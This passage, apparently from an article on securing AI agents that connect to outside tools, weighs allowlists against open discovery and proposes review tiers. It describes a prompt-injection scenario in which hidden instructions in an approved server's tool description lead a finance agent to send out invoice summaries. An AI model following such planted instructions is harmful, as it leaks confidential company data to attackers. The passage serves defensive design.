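The remote agent can suggest actions without having the authority to take them. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might return a list of proposed payments, which the company's own system checks against its supplier file before it pays anyone. Giving the agent a payment credential would be far riskier, because the company couldn't tell whether the agent had passed it to someone else.

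The remote agent's answers also need checking. The NSA warns that one agent's output can contain instructions that the next agent follows, and recommends filtering output even from vetted components. For the matching task, the client could accept only invoice numbers marked "matched" or "unmatched". Expiry is less effective here than for local tools because it only stops further transfers. The remote agent's operator still has the invoices already sent, unless it honours a promise to delete them.

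### Fixed allowlists and open discovery

The safest simple policy is a fixed allowlist, which limits agents to tools that a person has reviewed. It would have kept out the look-alike but not Harrow.

Microsoft's incident responders describe a scenario with the same weakness. A finance team's agent uses an approved outside server to validate suppliers' bank details. The server's developer adds hidden instructions to the tool's description that tell the agent to summarise the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its next call. Every call goes to a server on the allowlist, and the analyst sees a normal answer. Checking the description against a pinned hash would have revealed the edit, and strictly checking the arguments would have revealed the extra data unless the attacker hid it in a text field that the tool already used.

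Allowlists also go out of date. The abandoned servers in Glow's study had more than 17.3 million npm downloads after July 2025, and such a server could stay for years on a list without expiry dates. The study also gives some support to open discovery. In one session, the agent chose an old GitHub server from memory although GitHub maintains its own, and a search of a well-kept registry might have found the current one.

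Open discovery also saves work. According to SkillSafe's *NSA MCP Guidance*, Microsoft's Copilot agents used to need republishing whenever a connected server changed its tools. With dynamic discovery, they fetch the current list at runtime. Microsoft says it screens changed tools before activating them, but the company using the agent may no longer review each change itself.

Strict identity rules would exclude many small developers. In *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english*, the browser company Island found that 92% of MCP packages with an identifiable owner did not match a GitHub-verified organisation. Island calls this a weak signal, because GitHub's check confirms control of a domain but does not assess the package's security. A client that required a match would lose most of these packages and gain only modest protection.

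A company doesn't have to choose one policy for every task. It can let agents search openly and make admission depend on the data and the action:

| What the task involves | A tool the agent has just found |
|---|---|
| Public data and no changes | Connect automatically, without credentials |
| Internal data and no changes | Connect if the company already knows the publisher, with a low daily limit |
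| Confidential data | Hold until a person has reviewed the tool |
| Payments or deletions | Hold, and after review ask a person about unusual calls |

Under these rules, an agent could use Alice's weather tool on the day she published it, because the tool would receive only the name of a city. The client would still treat her forecast as outside text and wouldn't load it into a session with access to the supplier file. Northfield would have to wait for a review, perhaps a day or two. Most invoices aren't due that soon, and an employee can read any that are.
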